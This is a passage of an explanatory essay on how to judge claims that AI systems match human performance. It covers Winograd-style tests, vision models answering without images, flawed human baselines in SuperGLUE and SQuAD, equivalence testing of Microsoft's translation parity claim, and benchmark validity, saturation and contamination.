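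Kocijan and colleagues, who include Davis and Morgenstern, concluded that the challenge had failed as a test of common sense. They had assumed that because people use common sense to interpret the pronoun, a machine would have to do so too. Elazar and colleagues, whom they cite, attributed the apparent progress to lax scoring, leftover clues in the sentences and knowledge leaking from training text. When that team corrected for these, the models' scores dropped significantly. The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter had warned Davis in 2011 that the test would produce "ultra-clever brute-force techniques" instead of understanding.

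A model might also use what it has learned about sizes only when it resolves pronouns. One way to check is to test the same knowledge in another task, such as translation. To translate "The gardener used the shovel more than the rake because it was poorly made" into German, a system must decide whether "it" refers to the rake (*er*) or the shovel (*sie*). Emelin and Sennrich found in 2021 that translation systems handled such sentences badly.

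All this evidence concerns models from 2022 or earlier, so it can't show that current models lack common sense. Kocijan and colleagues acknowledge that the Elazar analysis covered only systems trained specifically for the task. Their criticism of the test still applies, because a high score on one narrow kind of question is weak evidence of broad knowledge. Even a perfect score on this text-only test wouldn't show that a system could recognise a suitcase.

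### Answering questions about pictures nobody supplied

Systems can often answer questions about images without using the images, even though such questions seem to test grounding directly. According to *Watch Before You Answer* (Zhang, Hwang and colleagues, 2026), Goyal and colleagues (2017) showed that early image-question systems relied more on the text than on the picture. Zhang, Hwang and colleagues then gave newer models the questions and answer options from three video benchmarks without the videos.

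| Accuracy without video (%) | VideoMME | VideoMMMU | MMVU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 25.0 | 9.8 | 19.8 |
| GPT-4o | 47.0 | 38.6 | 46.6 |
| GPT-5 | 48.2 | 41.0 | 57.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 51.3 | 52.7 | 61.0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 58.2 | 61.1 | 63.4 |

One question about a video asks where a person is pouring cooking oil. The options are the sink, the floor, the counter and the wok, so a test-taker can choose the wok without watching the video.

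Zhang and colleagues conclude that 40 to 60% of the questions can be answered from text alone. This is somewhat too high, because some of the correct answers were lucky guesses. If a model works out a share k of the answers and guesses the rest from four options, its accuracy is

k + 0.25(1 − k)

For VideoMME, k is about 0.44 for Gemini 3.1 Pro's score of 58.2% and 0.31 for GPT-5's 48.2%. These are still large shares for a benchmark whose designers tried to remove questions that could be answered without the video. They filtered out those that a leading model of the time could answer that way, but later models could answer more.

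Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) ran a similar experiment in *Mirage*, testing four leading models on six image and video benchmarks. Without the images or videos, the models kept 70 to 80% of their usual accuracy on average, though this figure includes lucky guesses. They often described the missing images confidently and in detail. GPT-5.1 did worse when the researchers told it that there was no image and asked it to guess, so explicitly asking a model to guess can miss some of the questions it can answer without the image.

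In the most extreme case, the team trained a small text-only model on the questions from a chest X-ray benchmark, without the X-rays. On new questions from the same benchmark, the model beat radiologists by more than 10% on average. Unlike the radiologists, it had trained on thousands of the benchmark's questions, so the comparison doesn't show who reads X-rays better. But it does show that a system could exceed the human score on this test without being able to see.

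A model that scores well without the picture may still use the picture when it has one. Lan and Walter (2026), in *Seeing without Looking*, found that removing much of an image barely lowered open models' scores on a popular benchmark. But the models did use the image, and removing much of it sometimes weakened their internal support for the right answer even when the answer stayed the same.

One remedy is to discard questions that models can answer without visual input. *DatBench* (2026) ran 27 models without images to find them. VideoMME shows that developers would have to repeat such a check as models improve. Another weakness is that some answers are more common than others. In *Where Do Vision Language Models Fail at 3D Reasoning?*, a 2026 study of spatial tasks, models without images kept part of their scores by repeatedly giving the same frequent answer.

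### When the picture matters

Kang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *HumanVQA*, compared 20 models with people on 960 image questions from ten benchmarks. Many of the questions are about spatial relations or small details. In one item from Winoground, one of the ten benchmarks, the choice is between the captions "some plants surrounding a lightbulb" and "a lightbulb surrounding some plants". The captions contain the same words, so only the picture shows which is right. Each of the 960 questions had two options, so guessing would be right about half the time.

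The human score depended heavily on how people saw the image.

| Human accuracy (%) | All questions | Winoground | V* (fine detail) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brief glimpse, question afterwards | 66.9 | 66.5 | 48.0 |
| Brief glimpse, question first | 68.7 | 70.0 | 47.8 |
| No time limit, question afterwards | 75.8 | 81.7 | 51.7 |
| No time limit, question first | 81.0 | 87.5 | 60.6 |

Thirteen of the 20 models beat people who saw the image for 80 milliseconds and read the question afterwards. Only six beat people who read the question first and looked for as long as they liked. The six included GPT-6 Luna and Gemini 3.8 Flash, but also Qwen2.5-3B, a small older model.

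Even the 81.0% probably understates what people can do. Participants saw the images at a fixed size and couldn't zoom in. Their best score on V* was 60.6%, compared with a published human score of 98.95%. Three benchmarks that depend on fine visual detail supplied 76% of the questions that strong models got right and most people got wrong, so the six models' lead may be partly due to the fixed image size.

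The results still suggest that current models can connect phrases to objects and positions in a picture, although some of the questions may be answerable without the picture. Bender and Koller argued that a text-only system could not answer a question such as how many dogs in a photo are jumping. The models in this comparison also learned from images, so their success doesn't refute that argument. HumanVQA also tests only still pictures. A model that can tell which caption fits might be unable to guide a robot's hand around the lightbulb, and testing that would require comparing people and machines on the same physical task.

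### Behaviour and meaning

Suppose a robot could reliably fetch any object people named, such as a coconut from a pile of fruit. Researchers could measure how often it succeeded, test whether it relied on its camera, and compare its errors with a person's. They could also examine its internal representations, which Ellie Pavlick argues is the way to find out whether a model has the structure that grounding is supposed to provide.

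None of this would settle whether the robot meant anything by "coconut". Harnad's behavioural test of grounding requires a system to discriminate, identify and describe the things its symbols refer to, but he says that passing doesn't guarantee subjective meaning, even if it is as close as anyone can get. The philosopher John Searle would not accept any amount of correct behaviour as proof of understanding. Levesque and colleagues, following Turing, claimed only that a system that passed their test would behave in a way that shows thinking in people.

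In a 2022 survey, language technology researchers split about evenly on whether a model trained only on text could understand language in a non-trivial sense. Part of that disagreement is about what "understand" means, which a better benchmark can't resolve. Lin suggests asking instead which tasks a system can perform reliably, and not treating its fluency as evidence of beliefs or desires.

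## What must a sound claim of human parity show?

People who disagree about what "understand" means can still find out whether a system does a particular task as well as people do. This requires a fair comparison, and many past comparisons used flawed human scores.

### A human score worth matching

*What's the Meaning of Superhuman Performance in Today's NLU?* (Declerck, Tedeschi and colleagues, 2023) examines how researchers arrived at the human scores for SQuAD and SuperGLUE. (NLU is natural language understanding.) The table covers five of SuperGLUE's ten tasks, and its last column gives the highest score among the five leading systems of the time.

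| Task | Source of the human answers | Hourly pay | People | Best system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReCoRD (reading with common sense) | Crowdworkers | $3.60 | 91.7 | 96.4 |
| MultiRC (reading several sentences) | Vote of four native speakers | Not stated | 81.8 | 89.6 |
| RTE (inference) | Vote of five people | $17.00 | 93.6 | 96.0 |
| BoolQ (yes/no questions) | Vote of five people | $23.75 | 89.0 | 92.4 |
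| WiC (word senses) | Average of individual scores | Not stated | 80.0 | 77.7 |

Declerck and colleagues suspect that low pay depressed some of the human scores. ReCoRD's workers earned $3.60 an hour, and the best system beat them by 4.7 points. But pay can't be the whole explanation, since the people who answered BoolQ's questions earned more than six times as much and also scored below a system. Haste may also have lowered human scores on SQuAD 1.1, whose creators advised workers to answer five questions in two minutes.

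The method of combining answers also affects the score. For SQuAD 1.1, the researchers took one worker's answer as the human prediction and compared it with the other workers' answers. For SQuAD 2.0 and most SuperGLUE tasks, they used a majority vote, which hides individual mistakes. If five people each get 80% of yes/no questions right and their mistakes are unrelated, the vote is right 94% of the time:

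10 × 0.8³ × 0.2² + 5 × 0.8⁴ × 0.2 + 0.8⁵ = 0.942

People tend to get the same questions wrong, so taking a vote usually improves accuracy less than it would if their errors were independent. A claim that a machine answers as well as a person should be judged against a single worker's score, and a claim that it answers as well as a panel against the panel's vote.

People also answered far fewer SuperGLUE questions than the systems did. For BoolQ they answered 100, about 3% of the test set. With so few questions, the human score of 89.0% has a margin of error of about six points, so the best system's lead of 3.4 points could easily be due to the choice of questions.

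Some answer keys are also wrong. One MultiRC question asks what factors cause changes in the motion of a moving object. The key marks "Mass of the object" as true and "The object's mass" as false, so anyone who treats the two answers alike loses a point.

Declerck and colleagues conclude that there was no real evidence of superhuman performance, and that without better tests nobody could claim that people were still ahead either. They recommend training and paying people properly, and publishing each person's answers so that others can recalculate the score.

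In *STREAM (ChemBio)*, McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) turned similar advice into a checklist for AI developers who report tests of dangerous chemical and biological capabilities. Developers should describe how they recruited people and got them to perform well, give statistics on the results, and explain how the human test differed from the AI's. Developers without a human baseline should say why and offer another comparison. These requirements would suit language tests equally well.

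Whether a model matches human performance can depend entirely on which people researchers recruit. In *Who is the Pronoun Pro?* (2026), people judged whether "they" was singular or plural. Native-speaking crowdworkers scored 69.0%, or 68.5% if they described themselves as experts in English. Local students who spoke English as a second language scored 80.8%. A model that scored 75% would therefore beat the crowdworkers but not the students. The paper concludes that the crowdworkers are probably not a suitable comparison group. That seems reasonable, but researchers should choose the group before they see its score, or they could pick whichever one gives the result they want.

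The choice of test items can also raise the human score. For *Humanity's First Exam* (2026), four people attempted each of 315 problems and got 80.3% right, without web search, calculators or AI, to match the conditions for the models. The researchers then dropped every problem that fewer than three of the four had solved. After further selection, 136 problems remained, and the human score on those was 90.8%. A reviewer checked the 50 remaining mistakes and attributed all of them to the solvers rather than to unclear questions. That check is valuable, but the 90.8% is still partly a result of selection, much as a model's score is on a test built from problems it failed.

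*TasteVal* (2026), a test of judgement in planning AI experiments, shows how much effort a strong baseline can take. The researchers hired 24 people with directly relevant experience and paid them to study the field for 4 to 16 hours before starting. They had the same time and computing budgets as the AI systems. At least two experts attempted each task, and the best attempt became the baseline. Like IBM's use of its best transcriber, this sets a demanding standard that a system could miss while still doing better than the average expert.

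### Showing that two scores are equal

Even with a good baseline, failing to find a significant difference is weak evidence of equality. In an equivalence test, researchers choose a margin before collecting data, the largest difference they would consider unimportant. They assume that the true difference is at least that large, and claim equality only if the data rule this out. In practice, they check that the entire confidence interval for the difference lies within the margin.

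Suppose the margin is five percentage points, so that parity means raters prefer the human translation between 45% and 55% of the time. When professional translators judged the accuracy of single sentences from Microsoft's 2018 system, they preferred the human version in 86 of 189 untied judgements, or 45.5%. The 95% confidence interval is

0.455 ± 1.96 × √(0.455 × 0.545 / 189) = 0.455 ± 0.071

or about 38% to 53%. It includes 50%, which is why the ordinary test found no significant difference. But it also extends well below 45%, so these judgements don't establish equality. The true figure could be 40%, which would mean that raters chose the machine three times for every two times they chose the human. (Equivalence tests often use a 90% interval instead. Here that would run from about 40% to 51% and lead to the same conclusion.)

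The ordinary test excludes ties, even though a rater who calls two translations equally good is giving evidence of parity. Läubli and colleagues found that splitting ties evenly between the two sides did not change which results were significant. With the same split, this interval also hardly changes, becoming 39% to 53%.

For the interval to extend only five points either side of an even split, the number of independent judgements has to be about

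n = 1.96² × 0.5 × 0.5 / 0.05² ≈ 385

A sample of 385 judgements is a bare minimum, because the interval then fits inside the margin only if raters split almost exactly evenly. A study would need about 1,050 judgements to have an 80% chance of passing when the two translations are equally good. It would need still more if several raters judged the same sentence, since their verdicts would not be independent.

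A company that wants to replace translators may only need to know that the machine is not noticeably worse. In that case, only the upper end of the interval matters, and at 53% it is below 55%. The 189 judgements therefore do support the claim that these raters found the machine's sentences at most slightly less accurate. The bigger problem was that the raters saw isolated sentences, and a larger study of the same kind would have narrowed the interval without fixing that.

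Statistics can help show how far a result extends beyond the items in a test. A NIST report, AI 800-3, describes statistical models for estimating "generalized accuracy", meaning accuracy on the wider set of questions that the test items represent. It applies them to 22 language models and three benchmarks, and also estimates each item's difficulty. These estimates extend only to questions of the same kind, so they can't make up for questions that test the ability poorly.

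### Whether the test measures the ability

Bowman and Dahl set four requirements for benchmarks of language understanding. A benchmark should be a valid test of its task, have reliable answers, contain enough items to detect differences that matter, and not reward systems for harmful social biases. The last requirement is partly ethical, but it also concerns validity, because a system can use a stereotype about who works as a nurse as a shortcut to the expected answer.

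To be valid, a benchmark must cover the full range of language in its domain and test every skill that the task needs. It must also have few enough shortcuts that a system can't use them to approach the human score. Bowman and Dahl know of no simple way to prove that a benchmark is valid. But researchers can check whether a clear improvement on it carries over to other tests, as it should for any reasonable test of the same task on the same kind of text. If it doesn't, at least one of the tests is probably measuring something else.

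Unreliable answers can make a machine look superhuman. Bowman and Dahl give the example of whether "Ed ate a burrito" implies "Ed ate a sandwich". Most American English speakers would say no, but some regulators have said yes. Suppose that 20% of a test's items are like this, that people split 60 to 40 on them, and that the answer key records the majority view. Someone who makes no mistakes and gives an honest opinion will score, on average,

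0.8 × 100 + 0.2 × 60 = 92

If 20% of a benchmark's examples are ambiguous, people split 60–40 on them, and the majority answer is marked correct, people who get everything else right would average 92. A system that has learned from the training data which answer is more popular could score 100, eight points higher, without reading any better. The 60–40 split is invented, but a study that Bowman and Dahl cite found significant ambiguity in 20% of examples from several inference datasets.

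In *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark*, Raji, Bender and colleagues (2021) argue that no benchmark can support claims about general ability. Their title comes from a children's book in which the Muppet Grover visits a museum that supposedly contains everything in the world. The rooms are arbitrary (one is for carrots), and a door marked "Everything Else" leads outside.

GLUE has a similar problem, in their view. Its creators asked colleagues for suggestions, received 30 proposals, and chose among them largely on practical grounds such as licensing and whether systems still had room to improve. The resulting tasks are all in English and only require systems to classify sentences or pairs of sentences. They don't test how context changes what a speaker means. SuperGLUE added other formats. When a Microsoft model passed the human score on SuperGLUE in January 2021, the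 company called this "an important milestone toward general AI".

Raji and colleagues don't think adding tasks to a benchmark would justify broad claims about ability. They want benchmarks for concrete tasks, and other methods, such as error analysis, for broader questions. Their objection is convincing against GLUE, whose creators did not choose the tasks to represent the abilities that make up language understanding. It is less convincing as a rule for all tests, because all exams involve judging a wider ability from a sample of questions. A broad claim could be reasonable if researchers chose the sample systematically and showed that scores on it predict performance outside the test.

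Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, tries to measure this by analysing many benchmark results together. Psychologists do something similar when they infer a personality trait from answers to many survey questions. In its simplest form, the idea is

score on a test = weight of the ability in that test × ability + error

Psychologists can't observe an ability directly, so they use a program to estimate it from the pattern of test scores. Kearns found that when this method is applied to language models, the estimated "ability" mostly reflects the number of parameters, because larger models do better on most tests. A rival method from computer science accounts for size but ignores measurement error. In Kearns's own model, size affects abilities, and abilities affect scores with some error. This model fitted public leaderboard results better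 than the psychologists' method and predicted scores on unfamiliar tests better than the computer scientists' method.

Combining benchmarks works well when their flaws are unrelated, because the errors tend to cancel out, but shared flaws remain in the average. Poliak and colleagues found six inference datasets partly guessable from half of each item, so guessing would still raise a model's average score across them. Kearns's analysis also compares models only with one another. To support a parity claim, researchers would have to show that the same tests measure the same ability in people as in models.

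### A test that still separates systems

A valid test can be too easy to support a comparison. In *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026) call a benchmark saturated when the leading models' scores are statistically indistinguishable and close to the highest level that seems achievable. They studied 60 text benchmarks and found high or very high saturation in 29.

Their index compares the gap between the best score, s₁, and the fifth best, s₅, with the standard error (SE) of that gap:

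saturation = exp(−R²), where R = (s₁ − s₅) / SE

An index near 1 means that the gap between the two scores is small compared with chance variation, and Akhtar and colleagues count 0.7 or more as high. When calculating the standard error, they replace the number of test items with its square root so that a few huge benchmarks don't distort the results. If a test has 10,000 items and the two scores are 90% and 88%, the index is 0.82. With the actual number of items, it would be almost zero, and the test would count as barely saturated.

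When Akhtar and colleagues used the full number, the ranking of the benchmarks stayed much the same, with a correlation of 0.92, but only 18.3% of them remained in the same category. The finding that some benchmarks are more saturated than others is therefore much more secure than the count of 29.

Saturation was somewhat more common among benchmarks over five years old (54.5%) than among those under two (42.9%), though the trend was not statistically significant. Larger tests were less saturated, partly because the index depends on standard error, which shrinks as items are added, but also because larger tests can detect smaller improvements. According to Bowman and Dahl, a few thousand items are enough to detect an improvement from 80% to 81%, while detecting one from 98% to 98.1% takes about a hundred times as many. They estimated in 2021 that labelling 500,000 examples ten times each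 would cost over $1 million.

A saturated test can still support a parity claim. Akhtar and colleagues point out that models may score near the top of a valid test because they have mastered the task. But if people also score near the top, the test is poor evidence that models have surpassed them.

### Questions the system has already seen

Contamination occurs when test questions, or close copies of them, appear in a system's training data. Declerck and colleagues cite an experiment in which BART, a language model, answered factual questions from memory. Its accuracy fell from 76% to below 2% when neither the question nor the answer had appeared in training.

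Keeping a test secret is worthwhile because it makes the answers much harder to memorise, but a secret test can still become saturated as models improve. Akhtar and colleagues found that private benchmarks were about as saturated as public ones, though this is weak evidence because their sample included only four private ones. NIST has started a programme that tests models on data they have not been exposed to, beginning with models that process both images and text, according to PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance*.

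*The Benchmark Ceiling* (2026) proposes that when regulators rely on benchmark scores, companies should have to disclose the benchmark's age, how saturated it is, whether anyone has checked it for contamination, and the qualifications and pay of the people who wrote its hardest questions. They could do this without publishing the questions. Even voluntary standards are at an early stage. NIST's draft guidance, *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, which was open for comment until March 2026, describes consistent practices as "only beginning to emerge".

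### Wording the claim

Läubli and colleagues end their study of Microsoft's translation result with five recommendations for anyone testing human parity:

- Choose professional translators as raters.
- Have them judge whole documents instead of single sentences.
- Ask about fluency as well as accuracy.
- Don't edit the human translations so heavily for style that they lose content.
- Use texts that were originally written in the source language.

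Changes like these mostly made the human translations look better, but the reasons for them would hold whichever side they favoured. For example, people usually read whole articles rather than isolated sentences. Läubli and colleagues acknowledge that their evidence comes from a few raters, one kind of text and one language direction. Researchers who can't follow every recommendation can still make an accurate claim if they state their test conditions.

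Many translation papers have no human ratings. Zouhar and Kocmi (2026), in *Pearmut*, classified 108 papers from three leading conferences in 2025. They judged that 81 needed a human evaluation, and 55 of those (68%) lacked one. Zouhar and Kocmi had a reason to emphasise the shortage, because they were presenting software that makes such evaluations easier, but they list every paper so that readers can check. A paper without human ratings may still show that a new method improves on an old one, but it can't establish human parity.

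Microsoft's 2018 paper did have human ratings. Its title, "Achieving Human Parity on Automatic Chinese to English News Translation", is even correct under the paper's own definition of parity, but someone who sees only the title won't know that definition. A title that the evidence supports would be longer:

> Crowd Workers Rating Single Sentences for Accuracy Find No Significant Difference Between Microsoft's Chinese-English News System and One Set of Professional Translations

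"No significant difference" replaces "parity" because Microsoft did not test for equivalence. The claim is limited to "one set" of human translations because another agency's translators might have scored higher or lower. The abstract would also need to mention that many of the Chinese sentences were themselves translations, and that the human translation scored higher on the sentences originally written in Chinese.
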